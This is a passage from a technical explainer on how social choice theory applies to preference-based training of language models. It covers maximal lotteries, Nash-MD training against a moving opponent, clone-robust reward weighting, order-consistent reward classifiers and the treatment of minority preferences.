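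The theorem behind the claim concerns comparisons between lotteries. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) studies a rule that collectively prefers lottery p to lottery q if

sum over a and b of p(a) × M(a, b) × q(b) > 0.

When both lotteries use only a and b, this sum depends only on the margin between those two, so opinions about c have no effect and Arrow's IIA holds. However, the collective preference can be cyclic. Simple majority voting also satisfies IIA and can produce cycles, but once lotteries are allowed, there is always at least one that no other lottery beats. The paper proves that if people's preferences over lotteries belong to a certain class, no other rule satisfies Arrow's conditions and treats everyone equally. If people instead maximise expected utility, the conditions are compatible only when each person divides the options into two levels, such as approved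 and not approved.

So IIA holds for the collective comparison of a with b, but not for the probabilities with which a language model produces them.

In practice, the narrower property fails too, because developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The equilibrium is then

π(y) proportional to reference(y) × e^(P(y over π) / τ),

where P(y over π) is the chance that y beats a response from the policy itself, and τ is again the price of moving. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which better options are more likely but never certain. Every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, so every response has some influence. If the reference model names all available colours equally often, the formula gives:

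| Penalty τ | Red and blue | Red, blue and green |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 0.1 | 27%, 73% | 31%, 64%, 5% |
| 1 | 48%, 52% | 37%, 36%, 27% |

At τ = 1, adding green puts red ahead of blue, the same reversal as in RLHF. This value of τ makes the penalty strong, since win probabilities never differ by more than 1. The penalty keeps green common in the policy's output, which favours red.

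### Training against a moving opponent

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed reward because the opponent changes as the policy learns. When preferences are cyclic, a policy that moves towards whatever beats its latest version can keep cycling without converging. For many standard methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average is impractical when each policy is a large language model.

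Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges by itself. At each step, it builds an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference model,

opponent(y) proportional to π(y)^(1 − ητ) × reference(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size. It then raises the probability of responses that beat this opponent:

new π(y) proportional to opponent(y) × e^(η × P(y over opponent)).

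With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (τ² × (T + 1)) after T steps. For τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set the probability of each response exactly, whereas language model training adjusts shared parameters using samples.

For language models, the researchers used an approximate version and varied the weight of the reference model in the opponent. They trained models to summarise texts and had a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries with those of an RLHF baseline:

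| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (a fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the Nash policies are better than RLHF, because the RLHF baseline was trained with a reward model and the Nash policies with a preference model, and the two models may differ in quality. Comparisons between the Nash policies are fairer. The policy trained against a fixed opponent beat that opponent 94% of the time but did badly against RLHF, so a moving opponent clearly helped. The best weight is less certain, since the results go up and down between 0.125 and 0.375.

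Preference models also require more computation at each step. Scoring eight responses takes eight evaluations of a reward model, while comparing every pair of them takes 28 evaluations of a preference model.

### Exact and approximate copies

Adding an exact duplicate of one alternative does not change the probabilities that maximal lotteries give the others. If the cycle contains two identical versions of c, they share c's 20%, and a and b keep 40% each. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) proves that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency, a stronger version of this property. Population-consistency means that if two separate groups of voters arrive at the same lottery, so does the combined group. No rule without randomness satisfies both conditions. The original proof used fractions of a population instead of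 individual voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result to finite electorates.

Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-copy of a response can still sharply change the lottery, even if the copy is extremely close to the original. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer a to b, so a gets all the probability. A slightly better wording of b might win over another 0.2%. If most people also prefer the new wording to the old, the new version beats both a and b and gets all the probability.

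Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, tackle near-copies while keeping a Bradley-Terry reward. Let r be the rewards learned from a pool, and r⁺ the rewards after adding a response y′ that is similar to an existing response y. They call a method robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance δ, making y′ similar enough to y guarantees that

|r⁺(y) − r⁺(y′)| ≤ δ, and
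|r⁺(z) − r(z)| ≤ δ for every response z in the old pool.

The standard fit fails this test. In the section on Borda count, for example, adding a second wording of c reversed the order of a and b.

Their remedy is to give less weight to responses in crowded regions. They represent each response as a point in space, such as a language model's embedding, and divide the space into regions according to which response is nearest. The weight w(y) of a response y is its region's share of the total volume, and each comparison of y with z is weighted by w(y) × w(z) in the loss.

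For instance, three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a response at (0.9, 1), near the last corner, lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The new response and the one at (1, 1) share the remaining 0.42. The closer the new response is to that corner, the less the first two weights change.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, assuming that each annotator values similar responses similarly and that the data contain the true preference percentage for every pair. The fitted scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which each opponent counts in proportion to the size of its region. In the population where 60% prefer a to b, b comes first whenever c has more than a quarter of the weight. c's weight depends on the size of its region, not on how many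 versions of c the pool contains.

Developers must therefore decide what counts as similar. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses. Arrow's IIA still fails because opinions about c affect the order of a and b. Weighting also doesn't solve the duplicate problem in choice prediction, since "dog", "cat" and "feline" get equal scores under any weights.

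The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three types of annotators who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. After they added near-copies, the topic that the standard fit rewarded most changed from romance to art, while the weighted fit's average rewards stayed roughly the same. They chose the example to illustrate the problem and don't claim that it shows how common such copies are. Ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not divide so neatly by topic. They also measured the regions within a cube in the high-dimensional embedding space. Most of that cube probably corresponds to no real description, but other choices of space gave similar results.

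### A reward that only has to get the order right

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) questions the Bradley-Terry formula for a different reason. If a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only the order of the scores matters. The paper therefore asks for order consistency, meaning that the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward, even if the gaps between scores are wrong.

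An ordinary classifier, like the Bradley-Terry model, can be used to learn a reward from preference comparisons. One method splits each comparison into two examples, labels the preferred response a win and the rejected one a loss, and trains the classifier to predict the label from the prompt and a single response. The logarithm of the predicted odds of winning serves as the reward. Because the classifier doesn't take pairs as input, developers can use standard tools such as decision trees.

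An earlier version, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), describes the target as the probability that a response wins a randomised comparison. If opponents come at random from the pool, this is essentially the Borda count. In the 60/30/10 population, a wins 60% of its comparisons with other options, b 65% and c 25%, so the classifier also puts b first, by 0.21 instead of 0.15. The classifier no longer assumes that odds multiply, but it still gives each response one score, so it can't represent a cycle. Its ranking also still depends on the pool. Unlike the Bradley-Terry fit, it doesn't adjust for the quality of a response's opponents, so it overrates responses that happened to meet weak ones.

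The theory assumes that a true reward exists and that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in reward. In a divided population, there may be no single true order to recover. The guarantee also requires the model to agree with more than 85% of the annotations, well above the accuracy of the InstructGPT reward models. In tuning with a KL penalty, the size of each reward gap determines how far the policy moves, so recovering the order is not enough.

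Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 experimental setups, using another reward model as the annotator. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. These experiments support the classifier for handling noise but don't test how it handles disagreement, because the simulated annotator had a single set of scores.

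### Majorities and strong minorities

A maximal lottery uses only the size of each majority, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Suppose 51% of people value a at 1 and b at 0.9, while the other 49% value a at 0 and b at 1. The lottery always picks a, even though its average utility is 0.51 and that of b is about 0.95.

No method can avoid all such mistakes with anonymous comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries do as well as possible in the worst case. If η again measures how consistently people choose, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times the lottery's, which matches the limit mentioned in the section on Borda count. The guarantee also holds for training with a KL penalty if the trained policy is compared with policies equally close to the reference model. But η/2 is large when people choose very consistently, and the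 guarantee doesn't prevent losses from falling on the same minority every time.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that maximal lotteries used to rank language models could favour models that did very badly on particular tasks or with particular groups of users. Their robust lotteries instead maximise the worst result over plausible changes in the mix of preferences. On large preference datasets, the robust lotteries gave more reliable win rates across annotators.

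Randomness doesn't necessarily protect minorities either. A maximal lottery randomises when majorities form a cycle or tie, not whenever people disagree, so in the example with a 51% majority, everyone gets the majority's choice. In a cycle, two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and whichever answer appears, most people would have preferred some other one.

Random dictatorship picks a person at random and outputs that person's favourite response, so in a 60/40 split the minority gets its favourite 40% of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that language models before tuning resemble this rule, with more weight for people who have written more text. Random dictatorship is also population-consistent and handles exact duplicates, but it doesn't always choose an option that beats every other by a majority. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* proves that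 only maximal lotteries have all three properties, so a developer who wants proportional shares has to give up at least one of them.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to learn proportional policies from pairwise comparisons alone. This is difficult because, as in the pet example, these comparisons don't show how many people have each response as their favourite.
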